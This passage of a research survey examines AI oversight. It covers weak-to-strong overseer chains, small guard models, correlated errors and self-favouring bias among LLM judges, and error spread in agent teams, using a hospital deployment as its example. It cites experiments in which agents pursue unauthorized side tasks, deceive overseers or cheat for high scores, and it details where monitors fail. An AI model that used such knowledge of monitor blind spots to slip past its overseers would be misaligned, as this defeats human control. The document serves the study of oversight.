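Suppose both are 400. With one step, the exponent of 10 is 1, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1 percent. With two steps, each overseer faces a model 200 points ahead of it in the game and wins 24 percent of the time. Both have to win, so the chain succeeds 5.8 percent of the time.

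The result changes if the first overseer is still 400 points behind in general ability but starts level with the target in the game, so that D is 0. One step then succeeds 50 percent of the time. With two steps, each overseer is 200 points ahead in the game and wins 76 percent of the time, so the chain succeeds 57.7 percent of the time. Three steps give 55.7 percent, so two is best. The chain helps because the game strongly favours overseers. An overseer with the same general ability as its opponent would have a 400-point lead in the game. For this general gap, two steps beat one only if the first overseer trails by less than about 226 points in the game, the point at which the one-step and two-step formulas give the same success rate.

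It is risky to infer from these results how the tiers in deployed systems would perform. In the chain, the weakest overseer only oversees a model somewhat stronger than itself. In a hospital's tiers, the small overseer oversees the most capable agent directly, and if it trails that agent by 400 points in the game, it escalates only 9 percent of harmful actions. Even with a chain, the hospital would still depend on strong models, because the last overseer has to be close to the frontier.

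### Ability or instructions?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether a lack of ability limits overseers. *No One Monitor Fits All* tested five models as overseers on two types of realistic agent task, using five strategies that included direct judgment, interrogation and debate. It scored them by AUC, the chance that an overseer rates a randomly chosen run with misbehaviour as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect overseer gets 1.

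GPT-4o gained 0.31 from "blind debate", in which the judge reads the debaters' arguments but not the record of what the agent did, so its score without debate must have been 0.69 or lower. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, improved less with every strategy. The paper concludes that monitoring strategies benefit stronger models disproportionately and do little for weak ones. If so, methods that might have let small overseers compete would mostly help models that are already good.

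But GPT-5 did best with direct judgment. Of these three models, the weakest gained little from a special strategy, the middle one gained a lot and the strongest needed none. That would fit a curve that starts flat, rises and then levels off better than a steady rise. Five models are too few to settle the matter, because a rank correlation with ability would be statistically significant, on the usual two-sided test, only if all five fell in exactly the expected order. There were also 50 combinations of model, strategy and task type, so a large gain in one of them could be due to chance.

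*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on the narrower task of deciding whether a service's reply to one customer contains another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program given the possible values for each field made no mistakes. The nine models averaged 60.9 percent and the best reached 70, compared with 50 for guessing.

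More capable models did not do noticeably better. The rank correlation between a model's ability and its shortfall was 0.15 (p = 0.71). But with nine models, a correlation has to be about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so this test could easily have missed a moderate advantage for stronger models.

Changing the instructions made a much clearer difference. Xu added one sentence asking whether the value was the right kind for the field, and the average score of seven models rose from 58.9 to 83.8 percent. Each model judged about 80 leaks and 80 harmless replies, so a single model's score is uncertain by roughly 8 points either way, and chance is unlikely to explain a 25-point rise in the average. Xu does not explain the remaining 16.2-point gap to a perfect score, and the models' ability may account for some of it.

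In a harder version, the leaked value looked just like the customer's own. No overseer, however capable, can beat chance on such a case from the reply alone. Six models also received the value that the service had stored for the customer, and averaged 68.2 percent. When Xu added a rule telling them to compare it with the reply, all six judged every case correctly. Likewise, a hospital's overseer might need a better model less than it needs the patient's record and an instruction to compare the reply with it, both of which the hospital can supply itself.

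But a rule doesn't always make a weak model accurate. In another of Xu's tests, the overseer had to decide whether a model's verdict on a claim merely followed the opinion of the person asking. GPT-4o-mini scored 50 percent with the right evidence and a rule, though it had scored in the high nineties with both on data leaks. The same rule lowered GPT-4o's score from 99 to 89 percent.

The two studies are compatible if an overseer's ability matters most where nobody can write down a good procedure. Any of Xu's models could compare two values once told to. *No One Monitor Fits All* asked overseers to judge whether agents had misbehaved on realistic tasks, and there is no 20-line check for that.

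### Overseers weaker than the agent

*Interactive Monitoring* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared overseers that were more and less capable than the agents they checked. The agents worked on ten tasks involving email, banking and similar work, and also pursued unauthorized side tasks that the experimenters had given them. The overseers could question the agents but could not stop them. Questions from less capable overseers reduced completion of the side tasks by 13.3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3.9 to 23.9), and questions from more capable overseers reduced it by 27.2 points (11.1 to 43.9). The intervals are wide because the experiment used only ten tasks.

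The two averages also cover different mixes of agents. DeepSeek V4 Flash reacted to questions far more than the other agents did, and it appears in two of the six pairings with a stronger overseer but only one of the six with a weaker one. Without it, the averages are much closer together, at about 10 and 16 points. In a fairer comparison, using the same four agents for each overseer, the strongest overseer, Claude Opus 4.7, reduced side tasks by 24 points, the mid-range Gemini 3 Flash by 23, and the weakest, GPT-4.1 mini, by 13.

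Shan and colleagues also tested the same three models with the power to stop the agent.

| Overseer | Score on a general capability index | Reduction in side tasks by stopping the agent | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 157.6 | 33.3 points | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.3 | 28.0 points | 6.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 134.3 | 19.3 points | 0.7% |

The order is the same, but the strongest overseer also raised the most false alarms. Part of its advantage may come from intervening more readily, and a hospital could imitate that by making a cheaper overseer stricter.

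Evidence is mixed on how much developers gain from being able to show overseers an agent's full reasoning. In the questioning experiment, overseers that saw only reasoning and other text reduced side tasks by 22.7 points, compared with 12.7 for those that saw only actions. But *No One Monitor Fits All* found that an agent's reasoning can mislead overseers on tasks where agents cheat to get a high score. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* also found that current overseers often do better with less information.

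A weak overseer can also get help from a strong model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this by having a weaker judge decide whether a stronger model had correctly solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle. In one version, the stronger model only defended its solution. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic that could endorse the solution or object to it. With the main set of prompts, adding the critic raised the judge's F1 score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. An F1 score is high only if the judge catches most errors and raises few false alarms. One critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

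Debate helped in three of the five pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections rather than repeating them. Those three pairings were also the most capable, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to show which of these differences explains the result. Either way, the method requires a critic stronger than the judge. A hospital using it could have its own small overseer reach the verdict, but might have to buy the critiques from a frontier developer.

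### The case for small specialists

An overseer doesn't need to be good at everything its agent can do. Supporters of small, specialized overseers add that training data for oversight is unusually easy to produce. Finding a situation in which an agent leaks patient records may take a long search, but confirming the leak takes only a moment. A developer can therefore collect many confirmed examples and train a small model on them. If this works well enough, universities, auditors and small companies could build excellent overseers without first building a frontier model or having a financial interest in the agents they check.

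The right training data makes a large difference. *StepGuard* (2026) reports the accuracy of small guard models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on records of agents' behaviour. Three guards trained on chat content averaged between 46.5 and 58.3 percent, while four trained on agents' behaviour averaged between 56.4 and 76.4 percent. *BraveGuard* (2026) describes giving an existing 8-billion-parameter guard further training on records of agents using computers. On a separate benchmark, the retrained guard outperformed the original and Qwen3-235B, a general model almost 30 times its size. The general models it beat were all open-weight, so this doesn't show that a small specialist can match the best closed models.

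By contrast, *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that general models were consistently better than specialized guards. It compared 13 general models with 7 guards on more than 1,000 records of agents using tools. A model's design mattered more than its size, and the best predictor of performance was skill with structured data, such as the nested fields in which software records a tool call. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, was almost unrelated to performance. The guards may have had too little training in reading logs, and more training could correct that.

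Specialized overseers can also do badly outside the conditions they were built for. *OSGuard* (2026) compared DeAction, a guardrail that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the same model given an ordinary prompt. DeAction was better on standard computer tasks, but it recognized only 21 percent of unsafe actions, while the prompted model recognized 48 percent. General models varied widely too, and being near the frontier evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will be a good overseer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 had average F1 scores of 0.60 and 0.62, while the best model tested averaged about 0.80.

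Sceptics reply that the most worrying harmful actions are hard to confirm. If an agent writes code with a flaw that expert programmers overlook, nobody will label it as harmful, and a specialist may even learn from it that such code is safe. More capable agents will probably produce more cases like this. An overseer with broad knowledge might still notice that something is wrong, while a specialist has little to rely on beyond its examples.

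Broad knowledge is not a reliable remedy, though the objection is serious. Two frontier models approved all 40 scenarios in an early version of Xu's benchmark as fair tests. A simple statistical check then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, which made the answer predictable.

*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) improves oversight by small models by having them answer only simple factual questions about the agent's record. A conventional program then combines the answers by strict logic. In the paper's example, a user wants a trip for at most $800, with a hotel stay that starts on the day the flight arrives. The agent stays within budget by booking a $450 flight and a $300 hotel, but the flight arrives on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on 15 March, so the program rejects the plan. With this method, a model with 7 billion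 parameters was more than 90 percent accurate at detecting deception by agents with 72 billion. Claude Opus 4.5, judging whole records directly on one of the study's benchmarks, was right 53 to 72 percent of the time, depending on the agent.

However, this study treated the majority vote of three frontier models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as the correct answer. The small overseer's 90 percent is therefore how often it agreed with that vote, and any mistake that most of the three models made would count as correct. A hospital could run such an overseer on its own machines, but it would still depend on the frontier developers to know how good the overseer was.

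## Experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes

Researchers have to compare models' actual mistakes to learn how much a hospital gains by buying overseers from three developers instead of one. They have mostly done this with exam questions, which are easy to ask and have known answers. On these questions, models from different companies share a large part of their errors, and the best models share the most. How far this applies to judging agents' actions is much less certain.

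### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used data from two leaderboards (public rankings of models by test score) in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong. They didn't count all agreement because any two good models would then look alike, since both are usually right.

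When two models both missed a question on HELM, the average pair gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random picks would match 33 percent of the time, because each question has three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. One pair on HELM, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

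Chance is a low bar, though. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and a tempting option will attract models that have nothing else in common. Differences between pairs are therefore more informative than the average. A regression on the pairs' characteristics gave these estimates, in percentage points of agreement:

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
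| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On HELM, which includes many closed models, high accuracy raised agreement six times as much as a shared maker did. A buyer who picks the most accurate model from each of three companies may therefore get more similar errors than one who picks three mediocre models from a single company. (The mediocre models would, of course, make more errors in total.)

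A third data set tested a task that relied more on judgment. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and Kim and colleagues rated a quarter of the résumé-job pairs themselves. More accurate models again differed from the human ratings in more similar ways. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference.

Kim and colleagues also graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. This judge model overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones. It credits a wrong answer when it made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer when it got the question wrong. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model answers 60 correctly. The judge got 5 of those 60 wrong, and the two models share 9 wrong answers, so the judge gives the weaker model 60 − 5 + 9 = 64. A stronger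 model answers 90 correctly. The judge got 13 of those 90 wrong, and the two share 4 wrong answers, so the stronger model gets 90 − 13 + 4 = 81. A frontier model that oversees a weaker agent would likewise be too lenient, because it would accept the mistakes it makes itself.

### Similarity after allowing for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

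CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if they were independent. Suppose two models each answer 70 percent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of questions and would pick the same wrong answer on 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 3 percent, for an expected agreement of 52 percent. If they actually agree on 76 percent, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A CAPA of zero means the models agree only as often as independent models would. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that both split their probability almost evenly between the same two options no longer count as completely disagreeing when their top choices differ.

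Independence here means each model is right on a random subset of questions. Eckhardt and Lee's theorem implies that questions hard for every model will raise CAPA above zero even if the models have nothing else in common.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble good judges and deserve high scores. But after a correction for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. It tended to be stronger for small judges, but a large Qwen model also marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version and the Llama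 model 51 percent. Judges also favored similar models from other families, so a judge from another company is not necessarily neutral.

They also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of other developers' models in the same band. The mistakes were more similar in the more accurate bands, and question difficulty explained little of the increase. If the trend continues, a hospital that combines overseers from different developers will gain least from combining the most accurate ones, because their mistakes will overlap most.

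Part of the trend could have a less worrying explanation. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining "errors" will be on questions with a faulty answer key or two defensible answers, and good models ought to agree on those. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlational. A causal test would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse, which is an unsolved problem.

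### Forecasts and newer models

Forecasting questions avoid faulty answer keys because forecasts are scored against what actually happened. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs.

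The events took place between 2019 and 2025, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Spiro removed the 154 questions that all three models got right with more than 95 percent confidence, and the average correlation barely changed, rising from 0.77 to 0.78. This filter would not remove questions whose answers were in the training data of only one or two of the models.

A bigger problem is that the method creates some correlation by itself, because every model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing, and their forecasts scatter independently around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro's figures therefore aren't comparable to Kohli's 0.39 for models that judge texts, and the résumé ratings have the same weakness. The direction of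 the errors is better evidence of a shared bias, since all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports the broadest measurement of current models, covering 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval 3.0 to 8.1). The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3 percent. The models therefore seem to share a complete blind spot that an average correlation doesn't reveal, although faulty answer keys could again account for some of the 17.

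These newer studies also compare models from the same family with models from different families. Kohli made this comparison for the nine models that judged texts. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) made it for 15 open-weight models and true-or-false claims. It used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations instead of its written answer.

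| Study and material | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed exam questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, another type | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Using models from different families lowers the correlation between their errors every time, but never by much. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93, partly because the panel was smaller and partly because the best judges got the same hard items wrong.

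Gorbett and colleagues also measured how often both models accepted a false claim, which is closer to what a hospital cares about. Pairing models from different families lowered this rate from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one type of probe and raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with the other. The gain from variety is small enough that a slightly less accurate partner can cancel it. For example, if two overseers each miss 10 percent of harmful actions, cutting the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 would lower the share that both miss from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. If the overseer from the different family misses 15 percent instead, that share would be 4.3 percent.

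### Judging one's own work, and one's family's

An overseer built on the same model as the agent might judge the agent too leniently, as well as miss the same things the agent misses. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes and emails. The models rated an action as safer when it appeared in the conversation as their own previous step than when a user presented it in a new conversation. The bias was strongest for actions the model had actually just taken, so developers who test a self-checking model on fixed examples will tend to overestimate how well it checks its own work.

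Starting a new conversation costs almost nothing and needs no second supplier, but it may not always help much. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well a model could find 150 errors planted in code and documents. Using a new conversation raised the model's F1 score only from 27.1 to 28.6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Telling a model that an action was its own made little difference to Khullar and colleagues' results, but Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a clear effect of labels in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten current models rated sets of story ideas on a scale from 1 to 7. Without labels, the models seemed to prefer their own choices, but this preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that put at least 81 percent of their ratings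 on two adjacent scores. With labels, the models scored a set about 0.4 points higher when it was described as "your own selection" than when it was described as another model's, regardless of who had actually chosen it. Labels may matter more when a model judges how original a story is than when it judges whether an email leaks a document.

Leniency towards models from the same family is harder to measure, because a judge may favour its own family's answers simply because they are good. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing how much support different judges gave the same family's answers. Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi unbiased under the usual method, but under the corrected one both gave their own family an advantage of 7.6 points. The advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families tested. The judges found text from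 their own family more predictable, and controlling for this removed about 60 percent of the effect. These were older open-weight models, and the order of the answers affected their verdicts more than family did. Swapping the two answers changed the verdict in 55 percent of comparisons.

Frontier models may be less partial. *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong leniency of this kind when frontier models graded answers on child safety. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five of six judges favoured their own answers, but two gave lower scores to models that shared their basic design. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) concludes that auditing within a model family is not enough, but that the best auditor from outside the family depends on which bias one wants to correct.

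Which model checks the work can matter more than whether a different model wrote it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each revised its own and the other's solutions to 116 programming problems, without running the code.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
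| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Review by a model from another company improved GPT-5.5's results but worsened Claude's. The best cross-company result was slightly below Claude's result alone. The reviewers had to rewrite programs, so the figures reflect skill at fixing faults as well as finding them.

### From exam questions to agents' actions

The most quoted of these numbers, 60 percent agreement when both models are wrong, has no direct counterpart in oversight. An exam question has several wrong answers, but an overseer judging a harmful action can make only one mistake, which is to allow it. Two overseers that are both wrong therefore always agree, so the hospital needs to know what share of harmful actions both would allow.

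A model usually gets an exam question wrong because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly. When overseeing an agent, it may also misjudge an action because it can't see a relevant fact, such as whether a patient consented, or because someone has designed the action to look harmless. Miss rates don't carry over from one setting to another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that a widely used guard model flagged 85 percent of violations in a curated set but only 54 percent of the hostile instructions in a test with agents, at nearly the same false alarm rate. The correlation between different models' errors could shift just as much, in either direction.

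Studies that use agents' records tend to report how often judges agree, which is a poor substitute for measuring whether they make the same mistakes. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), agreement rates among four judges of unsafe agent runs were mostly above 85 percent. Two judges that are each right 92 percent of the time and make independent errors would agree on 85 percent of cases, but so would two judges that are each right 70 percent of the time and share most of their mistakes. Agreement also depends on the question. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that it varied across six safety criteria.

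Still, a hospital should probably expect overseers from different developers to share some errors, though it shouldn't assume that any of the correlations above applies to them. Models share errors on exams, in mathematics and when judging texts, and hard or ambiguous items don't fully explain this. Even on sentences where at least 80 percent of human annotators agreed, Kohli's nine judges amounted to only 2.67 effective votes.

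### One model, different instructions

Some would reply that the model is only one part of an overseer. Ten copies of one model could fail on different actions if they had different instructions, tools and records. In Xu's experiments on data leaks, adding one sentence to the instructions raised average scores by 25 points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge whose scoring rubric had no category for half of the 30 kinds of defect found in a commercial agent. Giving the same model a second rubric might fill that gap, whereas adding a second model with the same rubric would not.

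The information an overseer uses can matter as much as the model it runs on. The judges in *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) disagreed largely because one, running on a Gemini model, never opened the evidence files in 64.5 percent of its completed checks. That difference was unhelpful, but a hospital could deliberately give an overseer different information from the agent it checks. If the overseer sees only the proposed action and the patient's record, a forged email that misleads the agent cannot mislead the overseer, whichever model it runs on.

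Rewording the instructions seems to do much less. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested one small judge with three versions of a prompt, and the judge gave 75 percent of 2.5 million outputs the same label under all three. Wording did change the other verdicts, but a changed verdict is useful only if it corrects a mistake. When models labelled documents for *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), errors on one task overlapped most between runs of the same model with different prompts. An older, smaller type of language model made noticeably different errors. Kohli also varied the prompts, which barely changed the number of effective votes, but every judge got the same new wording, so the experiment didn't test giving each judge a different prompt.

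Song compared a second review by the same model with one by a different model. Two reviews by the model that wrote the work, each in a new conversation, shared 52 percent of their combined findings, while reviews by different models shared 37 to 46 percent. Pairing one review by the writing model with one by a different model caught 57 percent of the planted errors, compared with 43 percent for two reviews by the writing model. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The records for the same-model reviews are also incomplete. Identical reruns found many different errors too, so a fair comparison has to subtract this variation before crediting new prompts or new models.

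### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would start with a large set of agent actions that people had labeled as harmful or harmless without relying on the models under test. Each overseer would judge every action at the same false alarm rate, because a stricter overseer misses fewer harmful actions regardless of which model it uses. The testers would then compare pairs of equally skilled overseers: one model run twice, one model with two prompts, one model with two sources of information, two models from one family, and two from different families. They would report the share of harmful actions that both overseers in each pair missed, and the share that every overseer in the whole group missed. Some of the actions should come from attackers who have had time to study the overseers.

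No published study appears to have done all of this. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) comes closest, testing panels drawn from 24 open-weight monitors of nine lineages. The monitors' skill affected a panel's performance, but their lineage made no measurable difference. The paper also cites earlier work that found gains from varying the monitors built on one base model.

These experiments are difficult partly because they need large samples. Testers would need about 7,000 harmful actions for each pair to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a joint miss rate of 4.2 percent from one of 3.3 percent at the usual significance level. Testing both pairs on the same actions would reduce that number, but hardly any organization has thousands of confirmed harmful actions by its own agents.

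Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no confirmed cases. The hospital could ask each overseer whether a message discloses patient data and, in a separate conversation, whether the same message discloses none. An overseer that answers yes to both questions is wrong about one of them, and two overseers that do so on the same message share an error. In the study's tests, this method detected between 30 and 78 percent of the errors that two models shared in their written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. It can't detect a shared error when both overseers accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct answers would be.

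## Experiments on how agent teams are organized

Overseers that judge separately can fail together because they are alike. Agents on a team can also fail together because they read one another's messages and build on one another's work. How far an error spreads depends on who reads whom, and on who checks work before someone else relies on it. Experiments that vary these arrangements suggest that a central agent catches some of the other agents' errors but spreads its own to the whole team.

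### Five structures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, most with three working agents.

| Structure | How the work flows | Where checking happens | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | Only in the agent's review of its own work | 7.2 |
| Independent agents | Agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them | Nowhere | 11.4 |
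| Hub with workers | An orchestrator assigns tasks and combines the results, over several rounds | At the hub, before it combines the results | 27.7 |
| Peers that debate | Agents answer, read one another's answers and try to agree | Among the peers, in each round | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | A hub assigns the work, and workers can also message one another | At the hub and among the workers | 44.3 |

According to Yan and colleagues, the hub design is one of the most widely used in practice. The hub tracks the progress of the whole task and decides whether to continue, change the plan or stop. This checking is meant to help finish the task well, not to stop harmful actions.

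*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarizes the first version of the study for Google Research. That version covered 180 configurations, each a combination of model, structure and set of tasks. The latest version covers 260, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Teams and single agents had the same total budget, so each member of a team had a smaller budget than an agent working alone.

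| Tasks | Single agent | Independent agents | Hub with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

The hub's success rate in finance was 80.8 percent higher than a single agent's, the largest gain in the study. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one worker can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. But independent agents, which had no checking, achieved about 70 percent of that gain, so most of it probably came from working in parallel. Peers that debated succeeded 61 percent of the time, almost as often as the hub, and they did better than the hub on web research, planning and office work.

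Every team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent at planning. To build a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team with a hub assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Changing one patient's drug order is probably more like building that wall than like analysing a company.

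Teams also stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks. This was the study's most robust result, and it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 further cases. A later account of the work, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, treats the threshold as a practical rule for choosing how to organize agents rather than a universal principle.

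### What the figure of 17.2 measures

The study also reports "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a hub. These factors can't be ratios of a team's failure rate to a single agent's. A single agent failed on an average of 54.5 percent of the tasks in the table, so even a team that failed on every task would fail only 1.83 times as often.

A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) leads to the same conclusion for more reliable agents. If each of n agents independently makes an error with probability p, and one error is enough to spoil the result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n times p. With three agents and p = 10 percent, the team fails 27.1 percent of the time, 2.71 times as often as one agent. *Biological Motifs* cites the ratios 17.2 and 4.4 as broadly consistent with its theorem, although the theorem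 limits the ratio for three agents to at most 3.

The latest version of the study separates two measures of amplification. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. Kim, Gu and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the table above give 1.14 for independent agents and 1.03 for a hub. Trace-level amplification, the measure behind the figures of 17.2 and 4.4, uses the text of the agents' records to estimate how much extra work they do because of coordination failures.

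The figure of 17.2 is puzzling even as a measure of extra work, because independent agents exchange no messages, so they have little coordination to get wrong, and they took only 58 percent more turns than a single agent. Trace-level amplification also did not predict a team's success once the analysis controlled for other features of the team (p = 0.66). The study uses one amplification value per structure for all tasks, which makes it hard to separate the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between structures.

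The study's counts of specific errors are better evidence that a hub filters errors. Agents left out facts they already had in 24.1 percent of cases when they worked independently, 11.2 percent when they debated and 8.3 percent under a hub. Contradictions fell in the same order, from 16.8 to 11.5 to 9.1 percent. The hub needed nearly four times as many turns as a single agent, and outside finance it did not raise the share of tasks completed.

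### How one false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single false claim through a team, using a model much like those for the spread of disease. In each round, every agent reads messages from certain others. If a message relies on the claim, the reader adopts it with probability β. An agent that has already adopted it drops it with probability δ, perhaps because it notices the mistake. While few agents hold the claim, the number that do grows if

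βρ(A) > δ

The table A has a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages and a 0 elsewhere. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the connections feed a claim back into the team. For a hub that exchanges messages with four workers, ρ(A) is the square root of 4, or 2. For five peers who all read one another, it is 4. If β is 0.2 and δ is 0.5, the claim dies out under the hub, where βρ(A) is 0.4 and therefore below δ, but spreads among the peers, where βρ(A) is 0.8.

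To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran five-agent teams for five rounds, 20 times per structure. For the hub, β was 0.67 and δ was 0, so nothing slowed the spread. At that rate, if the hub starts with a claim, about 67 percent of workers hold it after one round, 89 percent after two and 96 percent after three. Errors reach nearly all workers quickly because the hub is one step from every worker, and any two workers are two steps apart.

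These estimates come from tracking a meaningless codeword, which counted as having spread to an agent when the agent repeated it. An agent has no reason to reject a codeword, so a δ near zero is weak evidence of how often agents would notice a real mistake. The condition also misses some ways of spreading. In a chain, where each agent reads only the one before it, ρ(A) is 0 and the condition never holds, yet the codeword reached 92 percent of the agents by passing once down the line, without feedback.

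A more realistic test used a plausible but outdated notice about where a team's data were stored. In five of the six popular software frameworks for agent teams that it covered, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even though the teams included reviewers. A reviewer that is just another team member reads the same messages as the other agents and can make the same mistake.

### A filter for workers' errors and a broadcaster of its own

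The two studies seem to disagree about hubs because they differ in where the error starts. One found fewer errors under a hub, and the other found that errors under a hub reach every agent. Xie and colleagues used two frameworks with a hub and planted a false claim either in the hub or in one of the workers.

| Framework | Spread when the hub has the error | Spread when a worker has it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
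| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |

The pattern of connections explains only part of this gap. If every agent were equally likely to adopt a claim, an error at the hub would have about twice the early effect of an error at one of four workers under the spreading model. The observed ratios are three to five times larger than that, so the hub must be much less likely to adopt a worker's claim than a worker is to adopt the hub's.

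Suppose the hospital's orchestrator accepts a worker's false claim 10 percent of the time, and each worker accepts the orchestrator's false claims 90 percent of the time. If a billing agent misreads a patient's allergy, the mistake has a 9 percent chance of reaching the pharmacy agent through the orchestrator (0.1 × 0.9). If the orchestrator makes the same mistake, the chance is 90 percent.

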